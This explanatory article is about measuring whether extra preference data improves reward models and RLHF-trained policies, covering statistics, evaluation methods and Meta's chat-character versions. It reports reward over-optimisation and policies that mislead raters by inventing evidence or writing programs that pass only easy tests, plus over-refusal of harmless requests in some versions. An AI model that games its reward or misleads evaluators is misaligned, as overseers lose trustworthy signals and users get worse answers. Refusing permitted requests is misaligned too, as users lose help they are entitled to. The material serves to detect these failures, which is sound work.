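One of the smaller experiments is more directly relevant to a contract. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had written descriptions of each pair, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and other tools as well. The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain could be noise, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to be noise. Giving annotators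 more information and tools may help a team more than collecting several more weeks of the same labels.

The human part was also fairly cheap, although some of the researchers worked on the labels unpaid. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 labels in total.

### A formula for the gain in reward

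Accuracy is only a step towards better answers, so a curve for the quality of the chosen answers would be more useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend on moving away from its reference model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

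√(min(log M, K))

The intuition comes from picking the best of many random draws. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 random answers is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51, the best of 1,000 is 3.24, and the best of 10,000 is 3.85. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. For large N, the best of N is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.

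M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In the simplified model behind the formula, answers have independent qualities, so the data contains no information about any other answers. The most anyone could do with the data is pick the best of those 2M answers, which limits the gain to about √(2 log 2M).

Real comparisons are noisy and don't directly identify the best answer. But a team could take about √(2M) answers (316 for 50,000 comparisons), compare each with all the others, and rank them by their share of wins. Each answer is in so many comparisons that the errors largely average out. The logarithm of a square root is half the original logarithm, so ranking far fewer answers lowers the gain by a factor of only about √2. Noise and imperfect use of the data therefore change the size of the gain but not the shape of the curve.

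K sets a limit for a similar reason. Picking the best of N answers produces a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or roughly log N − 1 for large N. A policy limited to a divergence of K can therefore select from roughly e^K answers, the best of which is about √(2K) standard deviations above the mean. If K is already the smaller term, extra comparisons add nothing until the team lets the policy drift further. If log M is smaller, extra drift mainly risks over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising but real quality doesn't.

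Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. One fixed model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, and the researchers divided each set of answers into 300 pairs. They then trained "proxy" reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, a proxy picked the best of N answers, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored the choice. They recorded the highest true reward over all values of N.

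For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak reward, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Across the ten combinations of proxy size, noise and selection method, the √(log M) curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. The fit stayed close when a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, and when the researchers reweighted the answers by their scores instead of taking only the best.

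But plain log M explained 99.0% in the first case, practically the same. The two forms differed clearly only for the larger proxies with clean labels. The choice between them hardly matters for a team with one contract, because both curves look nearly straight over a single doubling. On the √(log M) curve, going from 40,000 to 50,000 comparisons brings about 3% of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000.

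The experiment's design limits the result more than the choice of curve does. Its raters were simulated and never changed their standards. The researchers didn't train a policy; they only selected among answers that a fixed model had already written. They also increased M by adding prompts with 300 pairs each, whereas a vendor typically supplies a few pairs per prompt. The result is best read as a forecast for more data of the same kind. It doesn't cover a batch whose answers come from a newly improved policy, or one whose pairs the team chose because they were difficult for the current reward model.

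### Was 1.2 points more than expected?

At 1.1 points per doubling, the team should expect 0.35 points from the new batch. Detecting that would take roughly 75,000 test pairs, using the same power formula as for the 1.2-point gain and the same disagreement rate of 11.8%. Labelling only the disagreement pairs would still take about 8,900 labels and cost $11,500, nearly as much as the batch itself. The training runs would be a bigger obstacle, because with a seed spread of 0.6 points, the team would need about 45 runs of each version even with unlimited test pairs.

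An ordinary batch of this size will therefore almost always produce the verdict "cannot tell". That's a reason to combine batches. The table assumes weekly deliveries of 10,000 pairs on top of the original 40,000:

| New batches tested together | Expected gain | Test pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 75,000 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 7,600 |
| 6 | 1.45 | 4,400 |

The real numbers would be somewhat higher, because reward models probably disagree on more pairs when their training data differ more. Even so, one test after four weeks is much more informative than four weekly tests. The team should still check the labels after every delivery.

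The measured gain of 1.2 points is more than three times the forecast. To gain as much from pairs like the old ones, the team would have needed about 45,000 more of them (40,000 × (2^(1.2/1.1) − 1)). If the gain is real, each new pair helped as much as four or five old ones, which suggests that the new batch had something the old data lacked, such as answers from a better policy, a neglected topic or more careful raters.

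The gain exceeds the forecast by 0.85 points, but luck could easily explain the excess, since the test alone has a standard error of 0.77. Whether the gain beats the forecast also depends on the slope used. At the 4.7 points per doubling in the steepest SafeRLHF result, 10,000 extra pairs would add 1.5 points, and a gain of 1.2 would be slightly less than expected. Differences in label noise alone can change the slope, so the team needs to estimate it from its own data and its own test set.

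### From the slope to a price

If a team has N pairs and gains s points per doubling, a further g points will take

N × (2^(g/s) − 1) more pairs

With 40,000 pairs and a slope of 1.1, the next full point takes about 35,000 more pairs, or $46,000 at $1.30 each. The point after that takes another 66,000 pairs, or $86,000. Each point costs nearly twice as much as the one before, even though the line on the logarithmic chart is straight.

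For a single batch, it is enough to divide its price by its expected gain:

| Points per doubling | Expected gain from the $13,000 batch | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.35 | $36,700 |
| 2.4 | 0.77 | $16,800 |
| 4.7 | 1.51 | $8,600 |

If a second test confirms the measured gain of 1.2 points, the cost would fall to $10,800 per point. If the next batch is less novel, its cost per point will move back towards $36,700.

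The slope can also set a stopping point in advance. At any moment, the cost of a point is approximately

price per pair × N × 0.69 / s

In the running example, another point costs about $33,000 at 40,000 pairs and $50,000 at 61,000. A team that would pay at most $50,000 for a point should stop buying ordinary pairs after about two more batches. For much larger collections, Liu and colleagues similarly propose stopping when another million cleaned pairs raises the average benchmark score by less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points.

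These prices are per point of reward-model accuracy and exclude the cost of training and testing. A point gained on prompts that users rarely send may be worth nothing, and the team has to decide separately what an improvement in the policy is worth.

### Buying pairs that beat the curve

The curve predicts the gain from more pairs drawn in the same way as before. A team can gain more than this by deliberately choosing which pairs to collect. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* identifies deliberate selection of training examples as one of the few conditions under which learning can be much faster than a power law.

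Adding new prompts usually helps more than adding answers to old ones. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions. They compared datasets of equal size, such as 55,000 examples made up of either five solutions to every question or 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions. The data with more questions consistently gave the better reward model, judged by how well it picked the best of 4 or 64 new solutions. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to human preferences. New prompts could plausibly still help more, because a second pair on the same prompt repeats much of the information in the first.

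Collecting comparisons of the policy's new answers also helps, though not for every task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) trained one summarisation policy only on comparisons of the original model's answers, and another on comparisons collected as the policy improved. People preferred the second policy 71% of the time. For continuing a text in a certain style, collecting all the data at the start worked about as well, possibly because style needs very little data.

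The team can also choose which pairs the raters see. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compared ways of choosing pairs and found that random choice wastes labels on redundant pairs when the budget is small, while methods that adapt to earlier answers get more from each label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) chooses pairs by their expected effect on the final policy. In the running example, a simple approach would be to generate 30,000 candidate pairs with the current policy, score them with several reward models, and send raters the 10,000 on which the models disagree most. People will have no real preference on some of those pairs either, so the team should mix in randomly chosen pairs and select its test pairs entirely at random.

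Pairs from the newest policy may add only the usual 0.35 points on the 2,000 old held-out pairs but two points on next week's delivery. The team should therefore keep a separate curve for each test set. If it bought a batch to cover new answers, it should judge that batch mainly by the curve for the next delivery.

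## Testing whether the policy itself got better

Every measurement so far has concerned the reward model, but users only see what the policy writes. The policy's average reward score can't show whether its answers improved, because the policy is trained to raise that score. Someone has to judge the answers directly, which takes longer and costs more than counting correctly ranked pairs. A team could skip this work only if the reward model's accuracy reliably predicted the policy's quality.

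### How well accuracy predicts the policy

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this by training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model with nine different reward models. The chat model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer each reward model ranked highest became the chosen answer, and one picked at random from its ranking became the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate policy on each reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, cast 12,190 votes on the policies' answers.

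The best predictor of those votes was plain ranking accuracy on a separate set of human preferences. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the votes. It rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly on the kinds of prompt where it did worst, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. How well a reward model ranked 20 well-known chatbots had almost no correlation with the votes, and its score on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

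With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and a more accurate reward model did not always produce a better policy. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a post about the same project, reports that on difficult prompts the reward models OffsetBias and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranked 59% and 62% of pairs correctly. Yet people clearly preferred the policy trained with OffsetBias. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, although the differences were within the margin of error.

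Malik and colleagues found an even looser link between a reward model's benchmark score and the policy's performance when they used reinforcement learning. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a standard algorithm. The policy's average score on nine tests was 54.1 before this training. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to about 60, the level that DPO reached with the same preference data.

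Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy had different origins. Some reward models came from Meta's finished Llama chat model, but the policy came from Tülu 3, another model built on the same Llama base. These reward models were among the best on the benchmark, but often didn't improve the policy at all. Reward models also did badly when they were trained on a different mix of prompts than the policy was. Malik and colleagues recommend copying a good reward model's training recipe rather than using the model itself.

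Their experiment probably makes the reward models look more alike than they are. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later decline, and the nine tests measured abilities such as mathematics rather than people's preferences. Still, the experiment suggests that the policies trained with the old and new reward models in the running example could easily turn out equally good, because those reward models share an origin and differ by only one or two points of accuracy.

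### Mistakes that do no harm

Part of the explanation is that ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed how a simplified policy responds to wrong scores. At each step, the push that training gives an answer is roughly

probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Scoring an answer wrongly therefore has little effect if the policy almost never writes it. A bad answer that scores below average becomes rarer, and it usually doesn't matter whether its score is slightly or much too low.

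Some reward model mistakes even help the policy improve. Suppose the policy writes a mediocre answer 30% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time. Their correct scores are 0.6 and 1.0, and the average score across all the policy's answers is 0.2. Training pushes the policy towards an answer in proportion to how often the answer appears, multiplied by how far its score is above the average. The push is 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 for the mediocre answer and only 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 for the excellent one. The mediocre answer therefore becomes much more common, and the policy may keep giving it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.02 and the push on that answer becomes slightly negative, so the policy moves towards the excellent answer instead.

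Shang and colleagues used this to define a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average for that prompt. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and used a separate reward model as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

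These correlations are much lower than Frick and colleagues' 0.77, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Frick and colleagues used DPO, a single larger model and human votes, while the other experiment used reinforcement learning, models of up to three billion parameters and a simulated judge. For a team deciding about a batch, both results suggest that accuracy is useful mainly for rejecting a bad reward model.

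Small differences between reward models can also change the resulting policy substantially. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that when several answers score almost equally, a tiny change in reward can abruptly change which policy is optimal. If two answers score 1.00 and 1.01, a policy that only maximises reward will always write the second. Rewarding some randomness makes the change gradual, as does the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. If both answers are equally likely under the reference model and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the best policy writes the second answer 52.5% of the time.

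### A ladder of tests

The tests below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Test | What it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Sampling and scoring answers, with no training | Covers only answers that the current policy already writes |
| Short training run | Part of the prompts and of the training time | May end before the policy learns to exploit the reward model |
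| Full training run | Often days for each policy, and several runs | Someone still has to judge the answers |
| Judge model | Very little per comparison | May prefer long or polished answers |
| Side-by-side comparison by people | A dollar or more per comparison | Needs thousands of comparisons to detect small gains |
| Live A/B test | A product with many users, and about a week | Measures behaviour, which may not reflect quality |

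In a best-of-N test, the current policy generates, for example, 16 answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. For each prompt, take the answer the old reward model scores highest and the answer the new one scores highest. If they differ, a person chooses between them. Suppose they differ on 600 prompts and people prefer the new reward model's pick on 55% of those. Counting the other 400 prompts as ties, the new reward model's overall win rate is 53%.

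Picking the best of N answers moves the output away from the original policy by a known amount:

KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula comes from giving each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's answers that score lower. All ranks are equally likely for a single answer, but the best of N has rank u with density N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-N answers, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The formula is exact if no answers tie and an upper limit otherwise.

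| N | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 |

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than this. A team would need to sample about 440,000 answers per prompt to reach a KL divergence of 12 with best-of-N. So best-of-N shows how a reward model behaves near the current policy, but not after a long training run. Best-of-N results are also easier to predict from a benchmark score. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers, the models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

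A gain in best-of-N therefore doesn't guarantee the same gain after training. Hou and colleagues found that trained policies improved considerably less than best-of-N results suggested. The benefit also shrank as the policy grew. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests was 4.4 points for a policy with 9 billion parameters and 1.9 for one with 200 billion. A team that tests a batch on a small policy to save money may overestimate the batch's value for a large one.

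Short training runs look more promising. Hou and colleagues trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts, and most of the improvement in mathematics and coding came early. A run on a fraction of the prompts can therefore show much of the gain. But if the new reward model's main advantage is staying reliable for longer, only a full run will show it.

Whatever their length, the runs should compare a policy trained with the full reward model to one trained with the old-only reward model, rather than to last month's policy.

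### Judging the answers

A language model can compare thousands of answers overnight. In 2024, the best combination of judge models agreed with 69% of human votes in LMArena's tests on difficult prompts, and the best reward model agreed with 67%. Today's models may well be better judges, and the team can check this by running a judge on its 2,000 held-out pairs.

A judge that agrees only moderately with people on single votes can still rank models well. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with only 66% of the votes, but its ranking of 20 chatbots correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking because its random mistakes largely cancelled out. But two policies that differ by one batch are much closer in quality than most of those chatbots. If a judge disagrees with people at random on 32% of comparisons, a true win rate of 55% will appear as 0.32 + 0.55 × 0.36 = 51.8%. Biases are worse than random mistakes because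 they don't cancel out. The team should at least show the judge every pair in both orders, since some judges favour the answer shown first.

Human comparisons avoid some of these problems, but detecting a small gain takes a lot of them. The calculation is like the one for reward models. A single comparison between two equal policies has a variance of 0.25, so an 80% chance of a significant result requires

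n = 2.80² × 0.25 / (win rate − 0.5)²

| True win rate of the new policy | Comparisons needed | Cost at $1.30 each |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | $25,480 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $6,370 |
| 55% | 784 | $1,019 |
| 60% | 196 | $255 |

Telling 52% from 50% takes about 4,900 independent comparisons. If raters judge four turns in each conversation and those judgements have a correlation of 0.2, the number rises to about 7,800.

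Gains of this size are normal. Before the public launch of Meta's chat characters, Nie and colleagues had people compare each new version with the one before. The new versions won between 50.2% and 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward models predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. The reward models therefore predicted the direction correctly but overestimated the gain.

Small gains can add up, and the total is easier to detect than each gain alone. Meta's third version won 37.4% of comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the seventh won 46.2%. Detecting a difference that large takes only about 490 comparisons per version. For a single batch, however, the team should compare the two policies directly. Comparing each with a fixed third model of similar quality would take about four times as many comparisons in total, because both win rates contain chance errors.

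Comparing policies over a conversation requires an extra precaution, because if the chat always continues from the answer the rater preferred, the better policy's earlier turns may help the weaker one later. Nie and colleagues instead continued each chat from one of the two answers at random.

The next round of labelling can supply such comparisons cheaply, as it did in Anthropic's project. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues had the new and previous policies write answers for the raters, partly to check that the new one hadn't got worse. In the running example, if half of the next 10,000 pairs compare the old-only policy with the full policy, the team gets 5,000 comparisons for little more than the cost of running a second model. The team has to choose those prompts at random, hide which policy wrote which answer, and count the votes before training on them. The main disadvantage is having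 to wait for the next delivery.

### Testing on real users

A live A/B test randomly assigns some users to the new policy and keeps the others on the current one. In its seven-day trials, Meta measured breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much they used them, counting only those who used them at all).

Depth can rise simply because light users leave. Suppose 50 people chat for ten minutes each and another 50 for two minutes each, an average of six minutes. If 25 of the light users leave, the average among the remaining 75 rises 22% to 7.3 minutes, although total use has fallen. Breadth would fall too, so the team needs both measures.

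Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the launch improved on the previous one in both breadth and depth, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. But preference data was only one of the things that changed between versions. Version 9 added pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. A different reinforcement learning algorithm raised it by 1.5% in another test. To measure what one batch contributed, a team would have to compare the old-only and full policies in the same live test.

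People can also engage more without benefiting. Someone who gets a correct answer immediately may send fewer messages than someone who has to ask three times, and a flattering character may keep people talking longer than is good for them. Engagement was Meta's stated goal for an entertainment product, so the trials measured what the company wanted to increase. A team with a medical or legal assistant would need a measure closer to benefit, such as whether the user solved the problem, or an expert's review of a random sample of chats.

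### Over-optimisation

If training continues for long enough, the reward score usually keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. This happens because of the drift described earlier, in which the policy's answers stop resembling those the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that even unlimited comparisons of the old policy's answers may not solve the problem. Those comparisons would produce the best possible reward model for the old answers, but that model generally isn't the best one for the new answers. Collecting another 10,000 pairs of old answers may therefore do little to extend how long the team can train before the answers stop improving.

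The simplest way to detect over-optimisation is to save several checkpoints during training and test each of them. These win rates against the starting policy are invented:

| KL divergence from the start | Win rate according to the training reward model | According to a separate reward model | According to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 54% | 53% |
| 5 | 61% | 57% | 55% |
| 10 | 67% | 56% | 54% |
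| 20 | 74% | 51% | 48% |

The team should use the checkpoint at a KL divergence of 5. If it tested only the last checkpoint, it might conclude that the batch had made the policy worse, when the cause was training for too long.

Over-optimisation also often has visible signs, such as longer answers or phrases that keep recurring. At one point, more than 4% of the Meta characters' replies contained "OMG" and more than 3% contained "mind blown". Best-of-N can give an early warning without any training. On a coding test, Frick and colleagues found that many reward models began to select worse programs as the number of candidates grew, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong program that the reward model scores highly.

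### Version 12

Version 12 was the one clear failure among Meta's deployed versions. Before its live test, the reward model rated version 12's answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic. Successful versions had typically scored between 50% and 65%, so this looked like the team's biggest improvement. On prompts from internal traffic, however, version 12 won only 43.7%. In the live test, breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

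Nie and colleagues concluded that training had moved the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. The policy had overfit to the user conversations in the reward model's training data, and its apparent progress did not carry over to other conversations. Emoji use had also risen sharply, but this was a less useful warning because emoji use had already spiked in version 11, which raised depth by 18.2%.

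In response, the team decided to keep the reward-model win rate below 65%, and ideally at about 60%. It also began treating a large gap between user and internal traffic as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits, and engagement rose again.

This is good evidence that a very high reward-model win rate can be a bad sign, but the 65% figure comes from one project and one failure. Meta also changed the rating instructions and the training data after version 12 to reduce the emojis, so the ceiling may not be the only reason for the recovery. A win rate also depends on the opponent, and a new policy could legitimately win 75% of comparisons with a very weak one. Another team could investigate when the win rate is unusually high for its own project or when two sets of prompts give conflicting results, and set its own ceiling once it has results from a few versions.

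### A scorer trained on separate data

A policy learns to exploit the mistakes of the reward model it trained with, which makes that model's scores a poor measure of the policy's quality. A second reward model, trained on different preference pairs, will make partly different mistakes. An improvement is more likely to be real if both models' scores rise. If only the first model's score rises, the policy has probably exploited a flaw in that model.

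This matters even more when comparing policies trained with and without the new batch. Each reward model, whether trained on all 50,000 pairs or only the old ones, will tend to give higher scores to the policy that was trained with it. The fairest scorer is a reward model trained on neither set. In the running example, the team could train one on next week's 10,000 pairs, which also contain more recent answers, before adding them to anything else. Starting the scorer from a different language model would make it even less likely to share the other reward models' mistakes.

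Meta did a weaker version of this for its chat characters. It trained policies with a reward model that scores each answer separately, then tested them with that model and with one that takes two answers together as input. Both reward models learned from the same preference data. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues went further by checking their policies with a more general reward model trained on public datasets.

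A separate scorer can cheaply judge tens of thousands of answers, which almost eliminates chance errors. But it doesn't remove errors that all the raters share, such as a bias towards confident answers. Shang and colleagues' experiment has a similar limitation because its "ground truth" was a reward model. They did see similar trends with a different reward model and with a GPT model as judge.

### Gains that are only apparent

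People often prefer longer answers, and a policy can learn this faster than it learns to be useful. LMArena's table includes a "naive verbosity" baseline, which chooses between answers based on length. On difficult prompts, it agreed with people 59.8% of the time, more often than five of the trained reward models. On questions with answers a program could check, it picked the correct answer over a wrong one only 46% of the time, worse than guessing.

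To see how much of a win rate goes with length, the team can fit a simple model to the comparisons:

probability that the new policy wins = σ(a + b × log(length of new answer / length of old answer))

The value σ(a) estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. Suppose the new policy wins 56% of comparisons and its answers are 30% longer on average. If a is 0.04, the estimate for equal length is 51%, so most of the gain is associated with longer answers. That part of the gain can still have value, because some answers are longer for a good reason. A cleaner test is to ask both policies for answers of about the same length and have people compare those. The team can check the effect of headings, lists and emojis in the same way.

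More worryingly, raters may see an improvement in correctness that isn't there. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using tasks with known answers. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Raters had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

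After RLHF, human approval of the model's answers rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the stories, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness hardly changed. The evaluators also made more mistakes. In one version of the story task, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. The trained models invented evidence or quoted it selectively, and wrote programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. The programming result is less surprising because the reward was for passing the two easiest tests.

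Later work has weakened the study considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the study's code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to a few hundred. In roughly 86% to 88% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward model wasn't given the story. Neither model had enough information to learn what was correct, so learning to be persuasive was almost the only way to raise the score.

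They then repeated one version of the story experiment with full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, instead of staying near 50%. When they brought back the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much, but not all, of the difference. They did not repeat the other versions or the tests with people.

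*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a LessWrong post covering the same critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many developers have to shorten long texts, and that they hid the story from the reward model on purpose because real raters often don't have time to check a long source. The second point fairly describes some rating work. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning these choices, and a team that noticed them in its own code would probably fix them.

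The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It is better evidence that training on judgements by people or models who can't check an answer may raise approval without raising correctness. A team can guard against this by including some questions with known answers in every side-by-side comparison. If the new policy wins more comparisons but gets no more of those questions right, the raters may be rewarding persuasion. Giving raters the source text and enough time to read it also helps. Before doing any of this, the team should count how many of its training prompts the code cuts short.

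### Checking what got worse

A policy can improve at what the raters compared and lose other abilities. By version 7, Meta's chat characters had become more engaging, but they did worse than Meta's own Llama 3 70B chat model on several standard tests:

| Test | Llama 3 70B | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 86.0% | 66.6% |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 46.7% | 39.3% |
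| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 87.5% | 84.8% |

Losing 17 points in competition mathematics may be acceptable for an entertainment product, but it would be a serious failure in a homework assistant. The table compares two complete training processes, so it can't show which data caused the losses. To check whether a new batch caused a loss, the team should run the same tests on the old-only and full policies. If both have lost 17 points, the new batch didn't cause the loss.

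Standard tests won't find every problem, so the list should also include behaviour that matters to the product. Meta's fifth version beat the fourth in side-by-side comparisons but broke the instructions for its characters in 22.2% of tested replies, up from 17.9%. Refusals of harmless requests also peaked in versions 5 and 6, at more than 30% on internal prompts. A model can win side-by-side comparisons despite such faults if they are rare in the comparison prompts or if its other answers have improved enough to compensate.

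Languages need separate checks too. Meta found that its characters often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, partly because the reward model scored English answers higher. Extra preference pairs and other training data reduced the failure rate on a difficult test set from 75% to 1.5%. An average over all users could easily have hidden this problem if few of them wrote in Hindi.

Small losses are as hard to detect as small gains. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, one policy's MMLU score fell from 71.4% to 69.4% after training with PPO, while a similar policy trained with another algorithm stayed at 71.4%. If two policies differ on 10% of a test's questions, detecting a two-point drop with 80% power takes about 2,000 questions. A 200-question test could easily miss a five-point drop and show "no significant decline". The team should decide beforehand how large a loss it would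 accept on each test, and check that the whole confidence interval stays within that limit.
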